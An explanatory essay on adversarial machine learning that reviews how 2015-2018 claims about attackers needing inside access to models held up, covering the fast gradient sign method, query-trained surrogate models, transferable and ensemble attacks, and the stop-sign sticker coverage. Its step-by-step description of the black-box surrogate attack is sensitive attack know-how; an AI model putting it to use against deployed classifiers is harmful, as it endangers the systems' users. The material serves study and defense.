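# How early expert judgments about the difficulty of attacking machine learning systems aged

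## What does an attacker need to know to fool a machine learning model?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defenses against them. To train a model, engineers collect examples, such as correctly labeled photographs or emails that people have marked as spam, and run a procedure that adjusts the model's parameters, a long list of numbers, until its answers fit the examples well. An attacker can tamper with the examples before training or try to extract private records from the trained model. In the attacks discussed here, the attacker changes only the trained model's input.

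In its catalog of attacks, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the idea of fooling a machine learning model to theoretical work from 1988 and experiments on spam filters in 2004. Interest grew quickly after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tried it on AlexNet, then a leading image classifier (a model that assigns one label to a whole picture), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took pictures that AlexNet labeled correctly and added to each a faint pattern computed for that picture. A person could hardly tell the new picture from the old, but AlexNet labeled all the altered pictures in their published sample "ostrich."

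Neural networks, the family of models that includes AlexNet, were starting to appear in cars, phones and content filters at the time. Between 2015 and 2018, researchers, engineers and journalists gave opinions on how hard such attacks would be outside a laboratory, and some of those opinions depended on what the attacker would have to know. Enough has happened since to check them, but doing so requires some vocabulary.

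An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or built so that a model gets it wrong. The alteration is called a perturbation, and under this definition it can be large and visible. Szegedy and his coauthors, who coined the term "adversarial example", used it for changes too small to notice, and much of the later work kept that restriction. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that few real attackers have to keep their changes that small, and used the wider definition.

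A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker may want any error, or one particular error (such as a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign), which is usually harder to get. The attacker may have to start from a given picture and alter it undetectably, or may be free to submit anything. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses, points out that without a threat model, a claim that a defense works is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. A claim that attacks are hard needs a threat model for the same reason.

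### Degrees of access

The attacker's knowledge was the most disputed part of the threat model. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internals, including its architecture (the layout of its layers and connections) and its parameters. An attacker with black-box access does not know the internals and can at most send inputs and see outputs. Many cases fall between these two.

| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do with it |
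|---|---|
| Parameters and architecture | Calculate directly which small changes do the most damage |
| Architecture, without parameters | Train a model of the same design as a stand-in |
| Training data, or data much like it | Train a stand-in of some other design |
| Output scores ("99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat") | See whether a change moved the answer slightly |
| Output labels only ("airplane") | See only whether a change tipped the answer over |
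| Nothing | Send one finished input and hope |

Attackers seem easy to rank by how much they know, and early writers ranked them this way. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) listed five levels. The strongest attackers had both the training data and the network. Below them, in order, were attackers with only the network, only similar training data, only the ability to query the model, and only a collection of past inputs and outputs.

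In practice, an attacker can have one kind of knowledge or access without another. A malware author may have thousands of malicious files similar to those in the training data but no way to query the victim's scanner. Someone with a copy of the model on an encrypted chip may be able to query it freely but know nothing about its training data. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a review of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, therefore scored four things separately: whether the attacker can query the model, how much each answer reveals, how closely the attacker's own data resemble the training data, and how much data the attacker has. They also found that research was concentrated on a few combinations of these factors. Many commercial services return scores for only the few most likely labels, and only one of the reviewed attacks was designed for that situation.

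The terms have also changed meaning. In the 2015 ranking, "network architecture" meant the layout and the parameter values together. A year later, *SoK*, a survey of the field by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), called an attack white-box if the attacker had *some* information about the model or its training data, even a summary. NIST now reserves "white-box" for full knowledge and uses "gray-box" for everything between white-box and black-box. A 2016 statement that an attack "needs white-box access" might therefore mean that the attacker must have every parameter, or it might mean far less.

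*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that researchers test defenses with white-box access because it permits the strongest attacks and so measures most accurately how much a defense can withstand. Using white-box access in an experiment doesn't imply that the researchers thought real attackers would need it. Real attackers can sometimes get it, though. The 2016 survey pointed out that companies compress models and ship them inside smartphones, where a patient owner may be able to extract them.

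### Why the direction of a change matters

Knowing a model's parameters helps an attacker mainly by giving them the gradient, a list of numbers that measure how the model's output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes starting with a picture of an airplane, working out which changes to the pixels would raise the probability of "cat", and changing them slightly in that direction. Engineers use the same calculation in training, except that they adjust the parameters instead of the picture.

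The best-known recipe is the fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. In symbols:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and x′ the adversarial example. J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Its gradient, ∇ₓJ, has one entry for each part of the input, and the sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Epsilon (ε) sets how far each part of the input moves. For an image, the formula shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount, up or down, whichever makes the answer worse.

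With ε at 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, the method made GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the day, classify a panda as a gibbon. At ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a much simpler model, which distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%. A change that large is visible, though people can still read the digits. An outsider who doesn't know the model's parameters, θ in the formula, can't compute that gradient directly.

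A toy model shows how much knowing the gradient helps an attacker. Its input is a grayscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, or 10,000 brightness values between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the products to get a score. It labels the picture "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" if it is below. Suppose a picture of a dog scores −0.4.

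For a model this simple, the gradient of the score is just the list of weights. An attacker who has the list brightens a pixel by 0.01 wherever the weight is positive and darkens it by 0.01 wherever the weight is negative. Each pixel then adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score. That is nothing much, but there are 10,000 of them, and they all push the same way:

10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0

The score goes from −0.4 to 0.6, and the dog is now a cat.

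Now take away the list. The attacker changes every pixel by the same 0.01 but tosses a coin for the direction. Each pixel still moves the score by 0.0001, only now about half of them push up and half push down, and they nearly cancel. The sum of n such coin tosses typically has a size of about √n steps, so the score shifts by about

√10,000 × 0.0001 = 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01

and ends near −0.39 or −0.41. Still a dog.

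The gap between 1.0 and 0.01 is a factor of a hundred, and guessing puts an attacker at an even greater disadvantage than that. To change the model's classification of this particular picture, an attacker with the weights needs to move each pixel by just over 0.004, about one brightness step out of 255. An attacker who guesses by coin toss needs changes of around 0.4, which would hide the picture under noise, and most attempts would still fail.

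The more inputs a model has, the larger random noise must be, relative to a directed change, to fool it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for a linear classifier with d inputs, random noise must be about √d times as large as the best directed change. They extended the result to nonlinear models whose boundaries between labels do not curve too sharply. Real data roughly fit this pattern. On handwritten digits of 784 pixels, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% with directed changes of about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise of size 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hard for a person to read but left accuracy at 51%.

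Numbers like these help explain why an attacker seemed to need inside knowledge of the model. That knowledge also seemed hard to get. Fawzi and colleagues wrote that full knowledge of the model "may be a hard assumption in practice."

But the toy model also shows that a poor guess at the weights can be enough. Suppose the attacker has the right sign for 5,500 pixels and the wrong sign for 4,500. The wrong signs cancel 4,500 of the right ones, leaving 1,000 pixels that push the score the right way. A change of 0.01 per pixel now shifts the score by 0.1, ten times as much as the coin tosses did, and a change of just over 0.04 flips the classification. The 2016 proof contains a similar result. An attacker who can search for the best change only within combinations of 100 random directions, out of 10,000, needs a perturbation about ten times the minimum, while pure noise needs one a hundred times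 the minimum. So the attacker needs a direction only somewhat better than chance. The attacker can get one by reading the parameters, and might also get one from a different model built for the same job or from the target's own answers.

The toy linear model explains why the direction of a change matters so much when there are thousands of inputs. Why trained networks are so vulnerable to changes in certain directions is a harder question, and still disputed. Goodfellow and his coauthors thought it was because real networks, like the toy model, behave almost linearly near any given picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by tracing how a network's output changes along the line from a picture to its adversarial version. The line crossed many separate linear pieces, more than lines in random directions tended to cross, which contradicts their assumption.

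### Four meanings of "hard"

Someone who asks how hard a model is to attack may be asking whether an attack exists, whether it works without access to the model's internals, whether it works on a finished product, or whether anyone will bother to carry it out. The answers can differ for the same system.

Existence is a fact about the model, whatever the attacker happens to know. OpenAI illustrated this with a model that stops reporting probabilities and reports only its top label. The attacker loses the clues, but every picture that the model labeled "cat" before is still a "cat" now; the holes are where they were. On existence the theory has become quite strong. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the type of network most common in image work and proved that, with at least 95% probability, a single gradient step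 flips the answer. For typical inputs the step has a length of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input as a list of numbers, and that is essentially the shortest that could work. (The theorem covers networks with random parameters, before any training, and leaves out one popular building block.)

The toy example leaves open whether an outsider can find a damaging change when one exists. The 2015 paper with the five-step ranking had already raised the question of how little an attacker needs to know. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) noted that finding the smallest change is not trivial even for someone who knows everything about the model, and that it is harder without the architecture and the training data. Forecasters should specify whether "harder" means that an attack takes a few more hours of computing or that it never succeeds.

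An attacker who knows every parameter of a model could still fail to fool a finished product that uses it, such as a self-driving car. The fast gradient sign method assumes that the attacker can set each pixel to an exact value, which someone putting a sticker on a road sign cannot do. The camera, the weather, the viewing angle and any software that resizes the image all affect the pixels that reach the model. Other software then decides what the car does, so fooling the model may not be enough to change the car's behavior.

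Whether anyone will attack a model depends on what they stand to gain and on what else would work. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate crops the picture or films a television screen, and viewers can see the change but don't mind because they want to watch the fight. This is an adversarial example in the broad sense, and the pirate doesn't need gradients or any knowledge of the filter's parameters to make it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published "real-world" attacks and set apart those that academics had carried out, without malice, on production systems. These attacks work, but it is less clear who would want to perform them.

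People still conflate these questions. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which deals with software that monitors network traffic for intruders, calls gradient attacks impractical there and gives several kinds of reasons together. Two are about access, since real attackers don't have the model's gradients and outsiders are not supposed to be able to query it. Another is about the product, because the software's measurements of the traffic constrain one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. Citing earlier work, the paper adds that there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to evade such a system. That last reason is about what attackers have chosen to do, and it could stay true for years after the others stop being true.

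## What did experts say about attackers' access between 2015 and 2018?

Experts who studied the attacks in this period mostly did not think that attackers needed inside knowledge. Several wrote that attackers had so far always had some inside knowledge, or that it was hard to get, but none of the researchers quoted below wrote that an attack was impossible without it. That claim comes mainly from August 2017 news stories about altered stop signs.

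Writers who said that an attacker needs to know the model seldom specified which of three claims they meant. They may have meant that no one had managed an attack without that knowledge, which could be true when written and out of date a week later. They may have meant that no one could, which a single success by an outsider would refute. Or they may have meant that no one would try, because attackers had easier options, and laboratory experiments provide little evidence about that.

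### "All existing attacks"

The best evidence for a mistaken consensus comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples*, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues posted in February 2016 and later retitled *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. In their revised abstract of November 2016, they wrote that "all existing adversarial example attacks require knowledge" of either the model's internals or its training data.

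"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" said that all existing adversarial example attacks required knowledge of either the model's internals or its training data. This described only earlier work, and the next sentence announced a new attack that required neither. The attack trained a substitute model on the target's answers and used it against models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google.

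Even as a description of earlier attacks, the sentence is narrower than it seems. Further into the paper, the authors explain that "training data" in the earlier work meant a labeled dataset that the attacker had collected independently. Someone who wants to fool a road-sign classifier, for example, can photograph road signs, which takes money and patience but not a contact inside the car company. The authors wrote that earlier attacks suited only strong attackers, either those "capable of gaining insider knowledge" or those able to collect large labeled datasets. They thought the cost of collecting such a dataset put attacks that relied on one out of reach for most people.

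Biggio and Roli (2018) had a different complaint about papers of this kind. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, they called it the "primary misconception" that adversarial machine learning began in 2014, when researchers became excited about deep networks. They dated the field's start to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, soon followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a simple filter while leaving it readable. Even earlier, Matsumoto and colleagues had fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingerprints made of plastic-like materials. By 2007 the subject had its own workshop at a leading machine learning conference.

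Biggio and Roli count Lowd and Meek's work among the pioneering black-box attacks. If they are right, attacks by outsiders on machine learning models were about a decade old when Papernot and his coauthors wrote "all existing." Their statement is true only if "adversarial example attacks" means the newer sort, on models such as deep networks. Someone who had followed spam filtering since 2004 would have had little reason to think that attackers needed a copy of the model, because spammers had for years been adding innocent words to their messages and guessing which ones would help.

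### Researchers who thought access was unnecessary

Papernot and McDaniel had never treated access as a precondition for an attack, and their 2015 ranking of attackers included those who could only query the model. In May 2016, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow wrote in *Transferability in Machine Learning* that an attacker could train a substitute model and use it to attack a victim "with very little information about the victim." By February 2017, Papernot routinely introduced the subject this way. In the summary of a conference talk to security professionals, *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Papernot said that attackers could target remotely hosted classifiers "with very little adversarial knowledge."

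In July 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio wrote in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* that adversarial examples were a security concern because they could be used in an attack "even if the adversary has no access to the underlying model." This was not a fringe view, since all three researchers worked at Google or had recently left it.

Their own evidence about attackers without access was thin, though. In almost all their tests they assumed that the attacker knew the model's architecture and every parameter, mainly so that they could use one model throughout. They expected the results to extend "trivially" to attackers without access because of transferability (the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another), but they said they had not studied in detail whether printed adversarial examples transfer. They did demonstrate an attack on a phone app without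 access to its model. The app recognized a printed picture of a washing machine but got altered versions wrong. This one demonstration showed that such an attack can succeed but not how often, so their claim about attackers without access was still a forecast, though they had good reasons for it.

*SoK*, a survey that Papernot and McDaniel published with two coauthors in November 2016, is more guarded. It calls white-box access "often difficult to obtain" but "not always unrealistic." It also warns that black-box attackers "may surprisingly jeopardize the integrity of the model output," although white-box access would give them finer control over the errors. On this view, inside knowledge helps attackers, sometimes a great deal, but they can do without it.

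The authors evidently expected some readers to assume that an outsider would fail, since they wrote "surprisingly." This is weak evidence that people who did not write papers on the subject held that assumption in 2016. The same survey includes a table of published attacks sorted by what the attacker had. It lists seven papers in which a black-box attacker made a model misclassify something, and the attacker had training data in only three of them.

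### Why the experiments gave the opposite impression

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, wrote that most of the literature in 2017 and 2018 concentrated on white-box attacks, which assume full access to the model, including its parameters. Researchers had reasons for assuming full access that were unrelated to what they thought a real attacker would need, but someone who looked only at the experiments could easily have concluded that attackers needed the parameters.

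In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues computed patterns for stickers and posters that made a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They assumed that the attacker had white-box access to the trained classifier. They called this assumption practical because an attacker without the model can usually probe the system and work out "a similar surrogate model based on feedback."

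Their other reason was Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule from cryptography that designers should assume the enemy knows everything about a system except the secret key, because designs leak. Researchers test defenses with white-box access for the same reason.

The word "usually" in the probing argument is open to some doubt. The paper cited earlier work to support it. In the paper's own experiment, the researchers did not probe a car and had trained the target classifier themselves, so the experiment could not show that an outsider would have succeeded. Some evidence came later from a similar stop-sign attack on detectors, which find objects in a scene before labeling them. Robohub's *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* reports that a sign designed to fool one detector also fooled another that the researchers treated as a black box, though less successfully.

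### The stop signs in the news

In mid-July 2017, AI researchers were "now debating" whether altered objects such as stop signs could fool a car's software, according to a digest of a Quartz story in the Grainger College of Engineering's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Within weeks, the general press was covering the stop-sign paper. Several outlets took the story from *Car and Driver*, and the part about attackers' access changed as they retold it.

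On August 4, Autoblog wrote that hackers would have to "know the algorithm the car's vision system uses" to classify signs, adding in parentheses that they might instead approximate the model from the system's feedback. This fairly summarizes what the researchers had written. The addition matters because a patient person who owns the same car might be able to approximate the model, whereas an attacker who had to know the algorithm would need a leak or a break-in.

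Samuels (2017), writing for IBM's security news site on August 10, omitted the alternative. He wrote that attackers "would need to access the classifier" and then run the researchers' algorithm to design the sign. He added that the risk was "limited now" but that carmakers should take note. An undated Grand Tour Nation post, *Apparently Self-Driving Cars Can Be Hacked By Stickers*, follows Autoblog's wording closely but also omits the parenthetical, so its version is that hackers "must know the algorithm." These two are the clearest statements that an attack needs inside knowledge. Neither writer gave a reason for ruling out the alternative, and both had probably just shortened someone else's paragraph.

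Other writers described inside access that the researchers never had. The researchers had trained a small classifier of their own on a public collection of American road signs. But Car Throttle's *Self-Driving Cars Could Be Fooled Into Dangerous Manoeuvres* said they tested an unnamed manufacturer's driving software after having "previously hacked into it," and The Drive's *Researchers Fool Self-Driving Cars With Stickers on Street Signs* said they examined "the programs cars use." Car Throttle's version makes a break-in look like a necessary first step, but its writer did not conclude that attacks were unlikely. He thought that criminals "can and will" get into a car's brain.

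IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) used the term "white-box access" for what is actually black-box access, the ability to "feed things in and see what comes out," as the owner of a self-driving car could by showing it signs. Readers would have thought that the researchers had attacked their classifier with much less knowledge than they actually used. But the article soundly concluded, much as the researchers did, that someone without direct access to the classifier could still use its answers to build a reasonably accurate copy. The writer expected real cars to have better classifiers than the one in the experiment, but thought it unsafe to assume that attacks like this would never work.

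A lot of the coverage made the attack sound easier than it was. Pascu (2017), in *Self-driving cars can be hacked with some stickers and a printer*, written for the security company Bitdefender, reported that "anyone with a decent printer" could apparently do it. IBTimes UK's *Tricksters can alter street signs to confuse self-driving cars* called it a trick that "even a prankster can employ." SC Media's *Subtle manipulation of street signs can fool self-driving cars* reported that the researchers had "tricked self-driving cars," though no self-driving car was involved. These accounts leave out that, although printing a sticker is easy, an attacker needs a model to compute what to print.

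One of the more sensible remarks on the subject came from a blog reader, Harald K., though it should not be counted as expert opinion. It appeared in the comments under *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (2017), a post on security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security. Someone had raised the prospect of "millions of mischievous teenagers." Harald K. replied that the teenagers would first have to learn to construct adversarial examples, which would require knowing "a bit about the target's architecture," the labels it uses and the attacks its makers had already prepared it for. Harald K. was claiming only that attackers would need partial knowledge of the target.

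The unqualified claim that attackers needed inside access was more common in the press than in research papers, but just as many press writers thought a color printer was enough. Even the two security companies disagreed. An article on IBM's site said attackers needed access to the classifier, while Bitdefender told its readers the same day that attackers needed a printer.

### What the researchers and the industry doubted

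Few of the stories included the researchers' own reservation that "this attack would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving ..." The *Fortune* article *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars* (Morris, September 2, 2017) quoted it from their online Q&A and also noted that they had not tested any commercial system.

This statement differs from those about inside knowledge because "as-is" refers to these particular stickers, which the researchers had computed for their own small classifier. They did not predict that an attacker who prepared stickers for a real car would fail, and their paper had said that such an attacker could usually build a stand-in. The field was also slow to test their caveat properly. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a much later study of commercial sign-recognition systems, Wang, Xie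 and colleagues wrote that existing work had still generally tried its attacks only on academic models.

Tarek El-Gaaly, a senior research scientist at the self-driving startup Voyage, spoke to *Car and Driver*, and Autoblog, Samuels and Grand Tour Nation all relied on him for an industry view. He argued that a car could use context to know that it shouldn't be doing highway speeds in a city, whatever a sign appeared to read. Many self-driving vehicles also had several cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), so engineers could build in failsafes. Even an attacker with a perfect copy of the sign classifier would have to get past these safeguards. Samuels reported that El-Gaaly still considered the attacks a cause for concern and thought they could become easier to imitate.

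One scientist at one startup is a small sample, and carmakers may have said other things in private. But he doubted that fooling a model would be enough to fool a car. That doubt concerns the finished product, so anyone scoring the predictions of 2017 should judge it separately from the question of attackers' access.

### The careful case for secrecy

Security researchers made the strongest argument that inside knowledge matters, though it concerned malware scanners more than cars. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, presented at a leading security conference in August 2018, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues pointed out that most security-critical systems use proprietary models, so attacks that assume white-box access "might not reflect actual capabilities of a potential adversary."

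By then, the obvious reply was that attackers could use a stand-in for the target model. Suciu and his coauthors answered that in most tests of stand-ins, the attacker didn't know the target's learning algorithm but did know its features, the measurements the model takes as input. Security companies tend to do the reverse, keeping some features secret even when the architecture is public. An attacker may know that a commercial malware detector looks at a program's system calls (its requests to the operating system) but not that it also uses a reputation score for the file.

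An attacker who doesn't know everything a detector checks can fool a stand-in model and still be blocked. Suppose a detector adds a file's behavior score to its reputation score and blocks any file with a total above 10. The attacker's file scores 8 for behavior and 7 for reputation, for a total of 15. The attacker doesn't know about the reputation score and has trained a stand-in that blocks any file with a behavior score above 5. The attacker rewrites the file until its behavior score drops to 4, and the stand-in lets it through. The real detector still blocks it, because 4 plus 7 is 11.

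To study such cases, Suciu and colleagues described attackers by the features and algorithm they know, the training examples they have, and the features they can change. (The FAIL in the title stands for features, algorithms, instances and leverage.) They then ran an existing attack under such limits and concluded that making adversarial examples that transfer was "more challenging than previously believed."

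The researchers quoted here doubted that the published experiments described real attackers, but none of them concluded that attacks were impossible or predicted that no one would attempt them. They noted that keeping a feature secret doesn't stop an attacker from changing it indirectly or finding a substitute for it. They also accepted that secrecy stops being a defense where attacks transfer.

Six years later, Fenaux and Kerschbaum came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that transferable attacks "might not be as difficult as previously thought." The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different attackers. Fenaux and Kerschbaum reviewed attacks on image classifiers and found that attackers who knew nothing about the model could make up for it with information about the training data or the training process. Suciu and his coauthors were asking about attackers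 who might lack several things at once. Image classifiers also leave less room for the kind of secret the malware company kept, because everyone knows their input is pixels.

### What an attacker with "zero knowledge" knows

Biggio and Roli made that last point too, when they corrected people who claimed that attackers needed to know nothing. By 2018 several papers had described attacks that required no substantial knowledge of the features, the algorithm or the training data, provided the attacker could query the system. Biggio and Roli kept a category for such attackers, called "zero-knowledge," but thought the name needed some clarification.

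Such an attacker still knows what the system is for. Someone attacking an animal classifier knows that its makers trained it on pictures of animals, and can collect some. The attacker also has to know what kind of change could affect the result. For a malware detector, this means knowing or finding out whether it analyzes a program's code or runs the program and monitors its behavior. Padding a malicious file with harmless code that never runs may well help it evade the first kind of detector, but it has no effect on the second, however many queries the attacker makes.

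Papernot and colleagues had conceded much the same in 2016. They wrote that their attacker must have at least partial knowledge of what goes into the model, such as images or text, and of what comes out. Choosing a design for the stand-in was therefore not much of an obstacle, they argued, because an attacker who knows that the target classifies images can pick a type of network that suits images. They said the number and size of the network's layers made relatively little difference.

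Biggio and Roli noted that an attacker knows a system's task just as any other user does. A company that sells an image classifier, for example, has to tell its customers that it classifies images. Attackers face a real obstacle when the company can hide what its system measures, as a vendor of malware detectors can. An attacker who guesses wrong may then spend a long time changing things that the detector doesn't measure.

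## Can an attack built on one model fool another?

An attack built on one model can often fool another. An attacker who can't read a model's parameters can compute a perturbation on a stand-in, called a surrogate model, and send the altered input to the target. The 2016 judgment that attackers could succeed without inside knowledge relied mostly on this method. It works much better when the attacker can make a fairly large change to the input and will accept any wrong answer.

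The idea goes back to at least 2013. According to the later paper *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Biggio and colleagues' *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* considered an attacker who collects data independently and fits an "auxiliary model" to it.

Szegedy and colleagues reported the same year that adversarial examples carry over between models. They wrote that it would be natural to expect a network's weak spots to be accidents of its training, and so to differ from those of a second network. They trained six small classifiers on handwritten digits, found the smallest changes that reduced each one's accuracy to 0%, and tested the altered digits on the other five. The attack carried over best between two linear classifiers that differed only in a training setting. The second classifier got 87.1% of the altered digits wrong, compared with 5.0% for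 digits altered by random noise of the same size. Between two networks with hidden layers, the error rate was only 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other, though random noise larger than those changes caused no errors.

They also split the training digits into two disjoint halves and trained networks on each. A "relatively large fraction" of the adversarial examples still fooled networks trained on the other half. This result was more useful to an outsider, because it meant that the surrogate could be trained on different data from the target.

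The low rates between networks are not surprising. A perturbation that is only just big enough to fool the surrogate leaves no margin for the ways in which the target differs. The toy cat-and-dog classifier from earlier shows how much margin an attacker needs. Suppose the attacker's surrogate has the right sign for 60% of the 10,000 weights, instead of the 55% considered before. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction the surrogate suggests then shifts the score by

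(6,000 − 4,000) × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.2

An attacker with the real weights gets 1.0, so an attack built on the surrogate has a fifth of the white-box effect. In general, if a surrogate has the right sign for a share p of the weights, the attack has 2p − 1 of the white-box effect, which is zero at 50% and half at 75%. To turn the dog into a cat, the attacker with the 60% surrogate must change each pixel by just over 0.02 (about five brightness steps out of 255) instead of 0.004 (about one step). The larger change is still hard to see.

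### Training a surrogate on the target's own answers

The 2016 attack by Papernot and colleagues, which uses the target's answers in place of an expensive labeled dataset, has five steps.

1. The attacker collects a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten examples of each digit.
2. The attacker sends them to the target and writes down the label that comes back for each.
3. The attacker trains a surrogate on these pairs of inputs and labels.
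4. The attacker makes a new, synthetic input from each existing one, which doubles the collection, then goes back to step 2 and repeats the cycle several times.
5. The attacker computes adversarial examples against the finished surrogate and sends them to the target.

The new inputs in step 4 come from a formula much like the fast gradient sign method:

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F(x))

F(x) is the surrogate's score for the label that the target gave x, and λ is the size of the step (0.1 in the main experiments). The formula moves each input in a direction that changes the surrogate's score quickly. The surrogate has to learn where the target switches from one label to another, and it learns this better from such inputs than from arbitrary ones. When the researchers used random noise as the synthetic inputs instead, the surrogates failed to learn.

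Their main target was a network hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained models for its customers. The researchers uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits and, 36 hours later, had access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They never saw its design. Starting from 150 other digits, they trained a surrogate that classified only 81.20% of test digits correctly, but MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they built using the surrogate. In a second run, they drew the 100 starting digits themselves on a laptop trackpad. After they doubled this set six times, to 6,400 labeled inputs, the surrogate was 67.00% accurate, and the target misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples built with it.

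For models hosted by Amazon and Google they also tried a simpler surrogate, a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier much like the toy one. These are the shares of adversarial examples that the two models got wrong:

| Queries used to train the surrogate | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with a more economical choice of inputs | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.43% | 92.05% |

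Eight hundred queries were nearly enough. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was itself a logistic regression, which helps explain why it was so easy to fool.

These numbers come from perturbations with ε = 0.3, which let each pixel move almost a third of the way from black to white. People can still read such a digit, but they can see that it has been altered. Any wrong answer counted as a success, and with large perturbations the models labeled most digits as 4s or 8s. The researchers had created the target models in their own accounts from a standard set of digits. They therefore showed that an outsider could fool a network of unknown design, which was the disputed point, but they did not break a product that anyone used. On a traffic-sign classifier that they trained themselves, the same perturbation size gave success rates of 64% to 69%.

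The surrogate didn't have to be accurate. One of the traffic-sign surrogates classified 60.12% of signs correctly, and its adversarial examples transferred about as well as those from surrogates that classified 71.42% correctly. A surrogate's design mattered more than the paper's summary ("limited impact") suggests. On a digit classifier attacked with ε = 0.4, adversarial examples from a surrogate with the target's design fooled the target 75.74% of the time, compared with 43.48% for a surrogate without convolutional layers, which suit images.

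According to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, an attacker who trains a surrogate on independently collected data "relies somewhat on luck" for the examples to transfer, while one who uses queries to train the surrogate to mimic the target can improve the odds by doing more work.

### Photographs and chosen labels

Attacks can also transfer between large models. A skeptic in 2016 could reasonably have doubted this, since small pictures of digits are an easy case. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested five well-known networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. They took 100 photographs that all five networks labeled correctly, altered them to fool one network and gave them to the other four. Depending on the pair of networks, between 61% and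 95% of the altered photographs fooled the second one too.

The changes averaged about 23 brightness steps out of 255. Changes of less than 2 steps were enough to fool the first network, but they didn't transfer well, much as the toy classifier would suggest. Whether the two networks came from the same family made surprisingly little difference. Photographs altered to fool VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 about as often as photographs altered to fool its larger relative, ResNet-152, did.

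With the existing methods, targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, "almost never" transferred with the chosen label. The second network usually mislabeled the photograph, but not with the label the attacker had chosen. ImageNet has 999 wrong labels for each picture, and when the attacker has only a different network to work from, it is much easier to push a picture of a dog out of the region that a network labels "dog" than into the region for one particular wrong label.

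Liu and colleagues attacked several surrogate networks together, as an ensemble, searching for a single perturbation that made them all produce a chosen label. For the first time, a large proportion of these perturbations also produced the chosen label on a network outside the ensemble.

The toy classifier illustrates why several surrogates are better than one. Suppose the attacker has five, each with the right sign for 60% of the weights, and their mistakes are independent. If the attacker follows the majority for each pixel, the sign is right about 68% of the time, and the attack keeps 37% of the white-box effect instead of the 20% it keeps with one surrogate. Real surrogates tend to make some of the same mistakes, which reduces the gain.

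The researchers also sent altered photographs to Clarifai, a commercial image-labeling service. They did not know its model or training data, and they had not queried it to build their surrogates. Its labels were also quite different from ImageNet's. Both targeted and untargeted attacks transferred to Clarifai. This was in November 2016, nine months before IBM's security site published the view that attackers would need access to the classifier to alter a stop sign. Attacks on cars raise further problems, but access to the classifier was no longer an obvious requirement.

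### Why different models share weaknesses

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation that fits the toy classifier almost exactly. They thought that networks trained for the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier, so their gradients point in similar directions. This would also explain why different models often give an adversarial example the *same* wrong label. To test this, they built adversarial examples on a deep network and checked how two much shallower models labeled them. The linear explanation accounted for a significant proportion of the shared mistakes, though they conceded that it didn't account for all of them. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* gives a simpler demonstration, in which two linear classifiers trained on different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s end up with visibly similar weights.

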